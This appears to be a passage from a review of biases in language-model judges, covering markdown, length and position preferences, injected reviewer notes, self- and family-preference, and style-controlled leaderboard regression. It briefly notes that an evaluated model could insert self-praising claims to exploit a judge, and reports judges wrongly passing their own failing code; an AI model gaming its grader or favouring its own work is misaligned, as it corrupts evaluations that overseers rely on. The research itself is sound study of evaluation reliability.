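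GPT-4 Turbo also scored between +0.61 and +0.78 for exclamation marks, emojis, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". Its score for lists was lower, at +0.42 in one of the paper's two tables and +0.52 in the other.

Other judges had different preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested six models trained specifically to predict preferences. Depending on the model, they chose the answer with bold text 38% to 99% of the time and the answer with emojis 15% to 97% of the time. A small amount of training data can produce such a preference. When the researchers trained a model of this kind on about 72,000 comparisons, after removing those with lists, it chose lists 51% of the time. Adding comparisons in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%.

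The order of the answers matters because judges may favour one position. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, with these invented results:

| Position of the markdown version | Markdown preferred | Prose preferred | Tie | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 10 | 10 | +0.70 |
| Second | 30 | 60 | 10 | −0.30 |

The average of the two scores, +0.20, is the preference for markdown. Half the difference between them, 0.50, is the preference for whichever answer comes first. A tester who ran only the comparison in the first row would have reported a style bias of +0.70.

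A bias score measures how consistently a judge prefers a feature when the answers are otherwise the same. It doesn't measure how large a difference in content the feature can outweigh. For example, a judge that favored bold text only to break ties would score +1 but would never choose a worse answer because it had bold text.

Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting outweighed a difference in quality. In one, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one. When they added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. Two examples can't show how often this happens. Measuring that would require pairs of answers that differ in quality by a known amount as well as in formatting.

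### Five judges and markdown

*Judging the Judges*, by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, applied the paired test to five judges from four companies. Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, so all five are now old. The test used 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and instruction following. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge compared every pair in both orders.

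In a second test, Gemini 2.5 Flash padded short answers with filler, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178.

| Judge | Bias score, markdown over prose | Bias score, longer answer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the judges clearly preferred markdown. GPT-4o's +0.10 could be due to chance, because with 100 verdicts and few ties the margin of error is about 0.2. Soumik calls style the dominant bias, which holds for both Gemini models and Claude, but Llama's preference for length was slightly stronger than its preference for markdown.

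The judges still preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. Soumik cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and each judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, but Soumik measured it with pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. Order still affected verdicts on real answers. When Soumik had the judges compare 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%.

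The preference for markdown also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version of every mathematics answer, a score of +1.00. On creative writing, Gemini scored +0.25, Claude scored 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Each score comes from only 20 verdicts, so small differences mean little. The pattern makes sense if headings and lists help readers follow a calculation but get in the way of a story. Part of the judges' preference would then be appropriate, and whether it is too strong depends on what readers want.

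### What two annotators can show

Soumik and one volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

These percentages understate the gap between Llama, at 73%, and the two people, because Llama called about a quarter of the pairs equal and preferred prose in only 3%, while the people never declared a tie. Llama's bias score on these pairs is about +0.70, compared with about +0.13 for both the people and GPT-4o.

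Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at 13 percentage points, so it could be as high as 70%, still well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. But this margin covers only chance variation in 60 verdicts, and two other annotators might have had quite different tastes. One of the annotators had also designed the study. A third volunteer chose the first answer in all 30 pairs, and Soumik left those results out.

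The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, close to the roughly 50% expected from random choices. Soumik takes this as a sign that the choice is ambiguous for human readers. It could also mean that the annotators had different tastes or didn't think much about their choices. The study shows that two readers did not share the near-unanimous preference of some judges. It can't show how often a benchmark's users would choose markdown or, with about six pairs per topic, whether they would want it more for mathematics than for fiction.

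The annotators saw rendered headings and bullet points, while the language-model judges read the hash signs and asterisks that produce them.

### Better agreement without less style bias

Soumik also compared nine ways of prompting the judges, five of which appear in the main results. In the baseline, the judge gave a verdict and a reason. In the order swap, the judge compared the answers twice, in opposite orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. With the rubric, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and the totals decided the winner. In the step-by-step version, the judge wrote an analysis before its verdict. The fifth method combined all three techniques.

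This table gives each judge's agreement with human verdicts on the 400 MT-Bench pairs:

| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Step by step | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
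| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The combination helped Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash most, and those two gains remained statistically significant under both of Soumik's tests after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed, though the study could not reliably detect improvements smaller than 4 or 5 points.

Some of the gains may come from judges declaring ties at a rate closer to the human one. The human verdicts were ties in 24% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties in 4% with the baseline prompt and 16% with the combination. Claude's improvement needs another explanation, because its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%.

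The order swap did worse on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. It lowered every judge's accuracy there by 1.5 to 11 points, because it turned conflicting verdicts into ties and a tie is never correct on LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and did not lower any other judge's accuracy.

Soumik separately measured whether the judges became less biased towards markdown, which the results above do not show. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The order swap changed the scores by no more than 0.06, as one would expect, since a judge that prefers markdown in both orders gives the same verdict twice.

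The combination had the largest effect on agreement but changed the judges' preference for markdown only slightly. Llama's markdown bias score fell from 0.40 to 0.35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.74. Claude's rose from 0.68 to 0.73, even though Claude agreed with people 11.5 percentage points more often.

The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of answer pairs. MT-Bench answers often differ in content, so a judge that compares content more accurately will agree with people more often, but it can still choose markdown whenever the content is equal. The human voters may also have preferred formatted answers, in which case a judge with the same preference would agree with them more often.

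Asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised the judges' scores for longer answers, from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.06 for Claude. Anyone who changes a judge's prompt to fix one bias should therefore measure the others again.

Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Both are reasonable, but neither was among the nine strategies. An instruction alone may not be enough, since the judges in the padding experiment by Lukassen and colleagues reacted to length even though their prompt told them to ignore it.

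### When more than one thing changes

In the first version of *Judging the Judges*, the markdown answer always came first, and all five judges had bias scores between +0.76 and +0.92. Soumik later added the reversed pairs, and GPT-4o's score fell to +0.10. If GPT-4o still scored at least +0.76 with markdown first, it must have scored −0.56 or lower with markdown second to average +0.10. It would then mostly have been choosing the first answer, even though it showed almost no position bias on identical answers. Part of the drop might come from a change in GPT-4o itself, because Soumik used a model name that can point to different versions over time.

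The correction also changed the advice. In the first version, combining the prompts appeared to be the best remedy for style bias, lowering the average score from 0.84 to 0.58. That advantage disappeared once the data included both orders.

A similar mistake reversed some of the results on length. Gemini 2.5 Flash was supposed to write a longer version of each answer, but 16 of its 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals. The first version of the paper did not track which answer was longer and concluded that all five judges preferred shorter answers. Soumik later counted the words and found that three of the judges preferred longer ones.

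Text length can also change how a judge responds to formatting. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, gave three judges the same statement with and without a bullet point and asked which version was more faithful to a source. The table shows how often they chose the version with the bullet point.

| Judge | Statements of one or two words | Statements of 16 words or more |
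|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% in English, 43% in Turkish | 81% in Turkish |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% in English, 89% in Turkish | 65% in Turkish |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% in English, 2% in Turkish | 0% in Turkish |

DeepSeek's preference reversed and GLM's weakened as the statements became longer. Without ties, DeepSeek's bias score went from −0.52 on short English statements to +0.62 on long Turkish ones. Length may not be the only cause, because the long statements came from a different model than the short Turkish ones, and no statement had both a short and a long version.

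The versions also always appeared in the same order, so Gemini's results could reflect either a bias against bullet points or a bias toward the position the plain version was in. Showing both orders and allowing ties would have separated the two explanations.

Ballı found the length effect while investigating a more serious fault. In the study, DeepSeek wrote false statements in Turkish, and the judges had to tell them apart from true ones. GLM was right only 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The result held when the sample grew from 50 items to 500 but disappeared when Gemini wrote the false statements, which made it look as if GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

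The real cause was a limit of five tokens, or word fragments. Ballı had set it for the judges' verdicts, but it also applied when DeepSeek wrote its statements. Five tokens are enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but DeepSeek's false statements broke off after about two words. The limit did not apply when Gemini wrote the statements, so those were complete. Ballı finally read the items and found that 81% were only the beginning of a phrase, such as "Of course", and 12% were copies of the true statement. With a higher limit, GLM was right every time.

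Ballı therefore recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating anything. If 30% of the items are faulty, a random sample of 15 has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.7^15) of including at least one. If 10% are faulty, it takes 44 items to reach a 99% chance.

A script can sometimes check that two versions of an answer have the same content. If the only change was to remove bold formatting, the script can strip the markup from both versions and confirm that the remaining text is identical. When a language model turns a list into prose, it has to add connecting words and may drop a detail or make a relationship clearer. A script can't determine whether the content is still the same after such a rewrite, so someone has to read both versions.

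Even a mechanical edit can change an answer's content. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with links, but this preference is not purely a matter of style, because removing a link also removes a source that the reader could have checked.

### Notes that could count as evidence

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested several cues that raise the same problem. They had seven judges score 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks, rating each answer individually from 1 to 10. In some versions, they left the answer unchanged but added a note about it, for example that few earlier reviewers had rated it highly. In others, a language model changed the answer's tone or length.

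The first column of figures shows how four of the notes changed the scores from Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 5.84 without a note. The second shows how people rated the overall quality of the answer with the note compared with the original, from 1 to 5, where 3 means equal.

| What the added text said | Change in the judge's score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Few earlier reviewers rated the answer highly | −1.56 | 2.97 |
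| The author is a known extremist | −0.94 | 2.98 |
| The claims have no supporting citations | −0.79 | 2.96 |
| Nobody has reviewed this AI output | −0.57 | 2.99 |

Llama 3.1 8B was one of the most easily influenced judges. The average change in score across all seven kinds of unfavourable cue ranged from −0.36 for GPT-4.1 to −0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues had less effect. A note that the answer had been "carefully revised" raised the score Llama gave by 0.77, but a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered it by 0.46.

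Rewriting answers in an exasperated tone lowered Llama's scores by only 0.07. Sarcastic rewrites had a far larger effect in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues, but that judge's prompt specified a friendly tone. Xu and colleagues also had six graduate students check 500 of the rewrites that changed tone or length. On average, the students rated the rewrites almost equal to the originals, and about 6% of their ratings put the rewrite lower in overall quality.

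The notes are harder to interpret, because a sensible reader might take them into account. Someone who can't check an answer about biochemistry, for example, would find it useful to know that most reviewers found it poor. Xu and colleagues collected the human ratings in the table to address this objection. Three graduate students rated 250 pairs for each kind of note. Their average ratings stayed within 0.04 of "equal", and Xu and colleagues conclude that the judges were overreacting to the notes.

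That comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the students saw the answer both with and without the note and could tell that the text was otherwise the same. The judge was given one version at a time, with no indication that an identical answer existed without the bad reviews. A fairer test would give some people the answer with the note and others the answer without it, then compare their scores.

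For a benchmark, the better argument against using the notes is that the model being evaluated could write them itself. An answer should not gain points for including a claim that someone carefully revised it, and a judge that rewards such claims is easy to exploit. Using the information could be reasonable if it came from a trustworthy source outside the answer.

Xu and colleagues also looked inside three open-weight judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers (4,096 in the Llama model). The researchers compared these numbers for answers with and without a cue, using cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points. From the differences, they estimated a typical shift for each kind of cue, which they call a bias direction.

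They then added the shift for bad reviews to Llama's internal numbers while it scored an answer that had no such note. This moved its scores by 3.43 points on average, compared with 0.31 points for random shifts of the same size. When Llama scored answers that did have the note, subtracting the shift eliminated 61% of the difference the note had made. Using the shift from one kind of cue in place of another had less than half the effect, so the cues do not all work through a single internal signal.

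The internal numbers also helped predict when a cue would lower a score. Given two answers, only one of which had dropped in score, a simple predictor using these numbers identified that answer 82% of the time on three benchmarks not used in its training. A language model that read only the text did so 63% of the time.

These experiments show that the bias directions can change a judge's scores, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that the judge normally relies on them alone. Their method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't provide for closed models such as GPT-4.1. It also can't determine whether a judge is wrong to respond to a cue. A judge that made sensible use of earlier reviews would still have to represent them internally, and changing that representation would change its scores too.

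## Testing for a preference for familiar wording and related models

To test whether a judge favors its own answers (self-preference) or those of related models (family preference), researchers leave the answers unchanged and compare judges. A tester can remove bold text from an answer to see whether the verdict changes, but rewriting the answer to hide which model wrote it also changes the wording, which may be what the judge is responding to.

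One explanation for why LLM judges prefer their own answers and those of related models is that judges favour text they can easily predict, and that these answers are the most predictable to them.

### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The likelihood of a token is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came. To describe a whole answer, researchers average the logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity puts that average on a more readable scale:

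perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of one half, the answer's perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so the same answer can have low perplexity under a Qwen model and high perplexity under a Llama model.

The idea that perplexity explains self-preference dates from work in 2024. The revised version of that work, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), compared eight models' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred a rival's. The difference, 0.520, was the highest bias score of the eight, and three older open models scored below zero.

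Some of that difference would appear even if the judge were unbiased, because GPT-4 was much stronger than most of its rivals. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 95% of pairs and voters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. Voters will prefer the rival in 14% of pairs, mostly by mistake. A judge that was always right would agree with them in only 32% of those pairs, compared with 99% of the pairs where they prefer GPT-4, and would get a bias score of 0.67.

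Wataoka and colleagues' follow-up test, which used perplexity, is more informative. They grouped pairs of answers by how much more predictable the judge found one than the other, then compared the judge's choices in each group with people's. Most of the six models tested favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people. In four of the six, this tendency was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship. The researchers could not test GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because its perplexities were not available.

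### What predictability leaves unexplained

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear among equally predictable answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that decided whether an answer met a given criterion. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

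Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on medical conversations. The programming result is clearer evidence that something besides perplexity matters, because the medical ratio is barely above 1. Even within that quarter, though, a judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others.

Judges may favor their own answers partly because they recognize them. On the programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

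In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Their selections differed enough that a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time.

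Seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. Those two placed at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every criterion. Chae and colleagues take the disappearance of self-preference as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But every selection used sentences from the same list, so little self-preference would be expected here even if judges prefer familiar wording.

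The judges did score a selection higher, by 0.43 points on average, when it was labeled "your own" instead of "another language model's", regardless of who had made it. A benchmark can avoid this label effect by not telling the judge who wrote an answer, but self-preference may remain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by about 8%.

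Predictable wording also doesn't explain why judges favour some languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The prompt told them to ignore the language, but most tended to favour English answers when the question was in English.

For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding language to the regression explained more of the variation, especially for Yoruba and much less for Chinese. Zhou and colleagues warn that their perplexity figures are noisy, partly because GPT-4.1 had to adapt each answer to the judge's phrasing. This noise makes perplexity look less important than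 it is and leaves more variation to be attributed to language.

### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of family preference, using four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family supplied both answers and a judge, but no judge assessed its own answers, which separates family preference from self-preference.

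The design is fully crossed, meaning that every judge sees every pairing. Four families form six pairs, and each judge compared every pair in both orders on 194 prompts:

194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments.

Awuni and colleagues scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged each answer's scores across the two presentation orders. If a judge chose a different answer in each order, both answers received 0.5. They calculated P(j, c), the average support that judge j gave to candidate family c, from 582 comparisons for each of the 16 combinations of judge and candidate family.

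The Qwen judge's support for Qwen is 0.160 higher than its support for the other families, while the Yi judge's support for Yi is 0.004 lower than its support for the others. On this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair.

But Qwen also wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so a fair judge would support Qwen more than Yi. Across the four families, this measure of bias had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength.

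### Holding the candidate fixed

To separate the two influences, split the support into parts:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c).

Here b(c) is the strength of candidate c, which is its average support from all four judges minus 0.5. The remainder, g(j, c), is the support judge j gives candidate c beyond what b(c) predicts. Family preference is g(f, f), where the judge and candidate both come from family f. The values of b add up to zero across candidates, and the values of g add up to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

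When a judge's own family gets 0.5 + b(f) + g(f, f), the other three candidates must get an average of 0.5 − [b(f) + g(f, f)] / 3 from that judge. Subtracting one from the other gives

difference between candidates = (4/3) × [b(f) + g(f, f)].

The strength b(f) is still there, which is why Qwen looked so biased. Now keep the candidate and change the judge. The other three judges give family f an average of 0.5 + b(f) − g(f, f) / 3, so

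difference between judges = (4/3) × g(f, f).

Comparing different judges' support for the same model cancels out the model's strength. Qwen's support is 0.620 from its own family's judge and 0.544 on average from the other three, a lift of 0.076. The remaining 0.084 of the original 0.160 came from the quality of Qwen's answers.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference between candidates | Difference between judges (lift) |
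|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The Yi judge favours its own family as much as the Qwen judge does. The lifts range from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and their average is 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The average stayed positive in every variation Awuni and colleagues tried, but its size was less stable, falling to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge, for example.

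The judges' sensitivity to order probably makes these figures too low. Averaging the two orders removes position bias, but it also turns each pair of contradictory verdicts into a tie, which hides any family preference in them. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge picked a different winner when the answers changed places. Random variation alone can't produce a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p in either order will pick different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Gemma's judge picked different winners in 78.8% of comparisons, which would fit a judge that picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

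### Length, quality and likelihood

Awuni and colleagues then tested whether other features of the answers could explain the increase in support. In a logistic regression, a shared model family added 0.270 to the log-odds of support, enough to move a 50% chance to about 57%. The coefficient was 0.301 after they controlled for answer quality, length, similarity of style, the families involved and the type of task, so length control would not have removed this preference.

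The check on style was less thorough because it used one overall measure of similarity, which does not isolate markdown, lists or cautious phrasing. If Gemma's answers contain more lists and the Gemma judge scores lists higher than the other judges do, the resulting higher scores would still count as family preference. Some of the measured preference may therefore be the formatting bias described in the previous section, which would differ between judges.

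Likelihood made a much larger difference. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2) when the judge and the answer came from the same model family, and −1.38 (a perplexity of about 4) when they did not. When the researchers added the judge's likelihood for each answer to a similar regression, the family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a 61% drop, but was still statistically significant.

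This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Related models learn from similar data, which could make them write alike and also favor the same qualities in an answer. A judge would then tend to prefer answers from related models and find them more predictable, even if predictability had no effect of its own. An answer may also be predictable to a judge because it is good. Adding a term to a logistic regression can change the scale of the other coefficients, so the drop can't be read as a share of the effect.

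To test for a causal effect, someone would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality, then see whether the judge's verdict changes. Awuni and colleagues did not do this, and they measured likelihood only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

### What a few points can do to a ranking

Awuni and colleagues compared the average lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval's length-controlled leaderboard as of May 2026. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points.

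The comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't show that eight pairs of models are in the wrong order. The lift is a difference between judges in a contest among four families, whereas AlpacaEval reports one judge's win rates against a fixed baseline. Also, a judge's preference changes the gap between two neighbouring models only if it favours one more than the other. If both come from the judge's family, much of the effect may cancel out.

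The choice of judges also changed individual results. A panel with one judge from each of the four families and a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave different outcomes in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. Family preference does not explain all of these changes. Using only Gemma's judge changed 58.3% of outcomes, but much of that comes from its tendency to pick the first answer.

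### Models that mark their relatives down

Family preference was positive in all four families that Awuni and colleagues tested, but other studies have found exceptions. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers. Three trained human raters scored the same answers on qualities such as completeness and accuracy. The researchers then fitted a regression that, leaving out a term for the quality being rated, has this form:

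judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it).

The leniency term accounts for judges that give every model high scores, and β measures how closely a judge follows the human scores. After these adjustments, γ measures any remaining preference for the judge's own answers (self-preference), and λ measures any remaining preference for answers from related models (family preference).

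GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down, especially on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Adding a length term barely changed these estimates. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. For example, a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the self-preference.

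The regression may not have removed all differences in quality, because human scores are noisy and a regression gives a noisy measure too little weight. Some of a strong model's real advantage can then be counted in γ, and a weak model can seem to underrate its own answers. The results partly fit this pattern, since Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest models in the study. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with average scores from judges in other model families, and when they left out the two weakest models.

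The direction of the bias can also vary within one model family. Pombal and colleagues found that both of their Llama judges rated their own failures too generously on programming tasks, with ratios of 1.17 and 1.34, but judged their own answers more strictly than others' on medical conversations, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.71. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges and reported a family lift of +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, however, the Qwen judge had favoured related models. A benchmark owner therefore can't rely on a single correction for each family and has to measure the judge's bias on the benchmark's own tasks.

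### Whether the related answers are really better

An LLM judge may favor related models because they write better answers. Comparing judges on the same candidate accounts for this if all the judges can see that the answers are better, but not if the related judge notices merits that the others miss. For example, a Qwen judge might follow a Qwen model's argument more easily and correctly see that it works. The difference between judges would then reflect better judgment rather than bias.

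Human labels can test whether a judge prefers a related model's answers because they are better. If so, people should tend to prefer the same answers, and accounting for their verdicts should shrink the family coefficient. Awuni and colleagues had annotators compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. On the 248 pairs where two annotators agreed and all the necessary data were available, the coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them.

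That counts against the objection but doesn't rule it out. The two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the 400 pairs, and any special insight a judge has may matter most on the pairs where they disagreed. Both annotators could also have missed a subtle merit.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than human labelers do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. Suppose the labelers prefer those answers 55% of the time, the related judge 65% and the control judges 60%. The related judge exceeds the human rate by 10 points and the controls by 5, which leaves 5 points of family preference. This difference was positive for most pairs of related models.

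When a program can check the answers, this preference can be measured without human ratings. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a programming test when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model, and about 12 times as likely when it came from a related model. The ratios are so high partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes as a judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

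Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failed answer as the other model's, depending on the other model, although the estimates were imprecise.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that question difficulty explains much more of the self-preference in earlier experiments. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how often it still voted for that answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, it had trouble with the question and was not favouring itself.

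On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, but the remainder varied widely. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4's average vote for its own inferior summaries was 17.8 points lower than for other models' inferior ones.

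## Adjusting a ranking for formatting and tone

If the tests show that a judge favours bold text or a cheerful tone, the benchmark's owner can keep the verdicts and correct the ranking by adding terms for formatting and tone to the AlpacaEval regression, which already adjusts for length. Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena, introduced such a regression in 2024, and other leaderboards have since adopted it. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from human votes, which also show that people share some of the judges' preferences.

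### Style terms beside model scores

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each measured difference between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = logistic[ θ(A) − θ(B) + γ(bold) · z(bold) + γ(lists) · z(lists) + … ].

Here z(bold) is how much more bold text A's answer contains than B's, in standard deviations, and γ(bold) is how much each standard deviation adds to A's log-odds of winning. The analyst fits the model scores θ and the style coefficients γ together, then ranks the models by θ alone, which is the same as setting every style difference to zero.

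AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, but style control uses one coefficient per feature for all models. The shared coefficient makes it possible to correct for a habit such as putting bold text in every answer. A model's own results can't separate the effect of such a habit from the model's quality, so the regression uses models whose amount of bold text varies between answers to estimate how strongly bold text is associated with winning. It then deducts that amount from the score of the model that always uses bold.

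The regression needs only the two answers and a record of which one won, so it works the same way on human votes and LLM verdicts. The developers of Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, also added style control, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. Arena's AutoEval service scores new models before enough people have voted on them. It replaces the human votes with predictions from a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of votes, and converts them into scores with Arena's usual ranking method. For models released after the training data ended, these scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the later scores from live votes. A reward model that predicts votes this well has probably learned the voters' formatting preferences too.

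Leaderboards usually convert θ into a rating:

rating = 1000 + 400 · θ / ln(10).

A 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds of winning, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

### Arena's coefficients

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the first version, which covered length, headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. A 20-token difference therefore produces a larger value between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where one is twice as long as the other, than between answers of 500 and 520, which are almost the same length.

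In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the adjustment. A script can count emojis, but tone requires judgement, so they had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Any labelling mistakes it made carry over into the adjustment.

| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, with length | 2025, with emojis and tone |
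|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | – | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest effect of the style features. Its 2024 coefficient of 0.249 means 28% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, or 43 rating points, compared with 5 points for lists. The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large before length was added to the regression, because longer responses tend to contain more lists.

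Small coefficients still produced large changes in rank. When length and formatting were controlled for, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th place in August 2024 and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus would have risen two places with a control for length alone and eight with a control for formatting alone.

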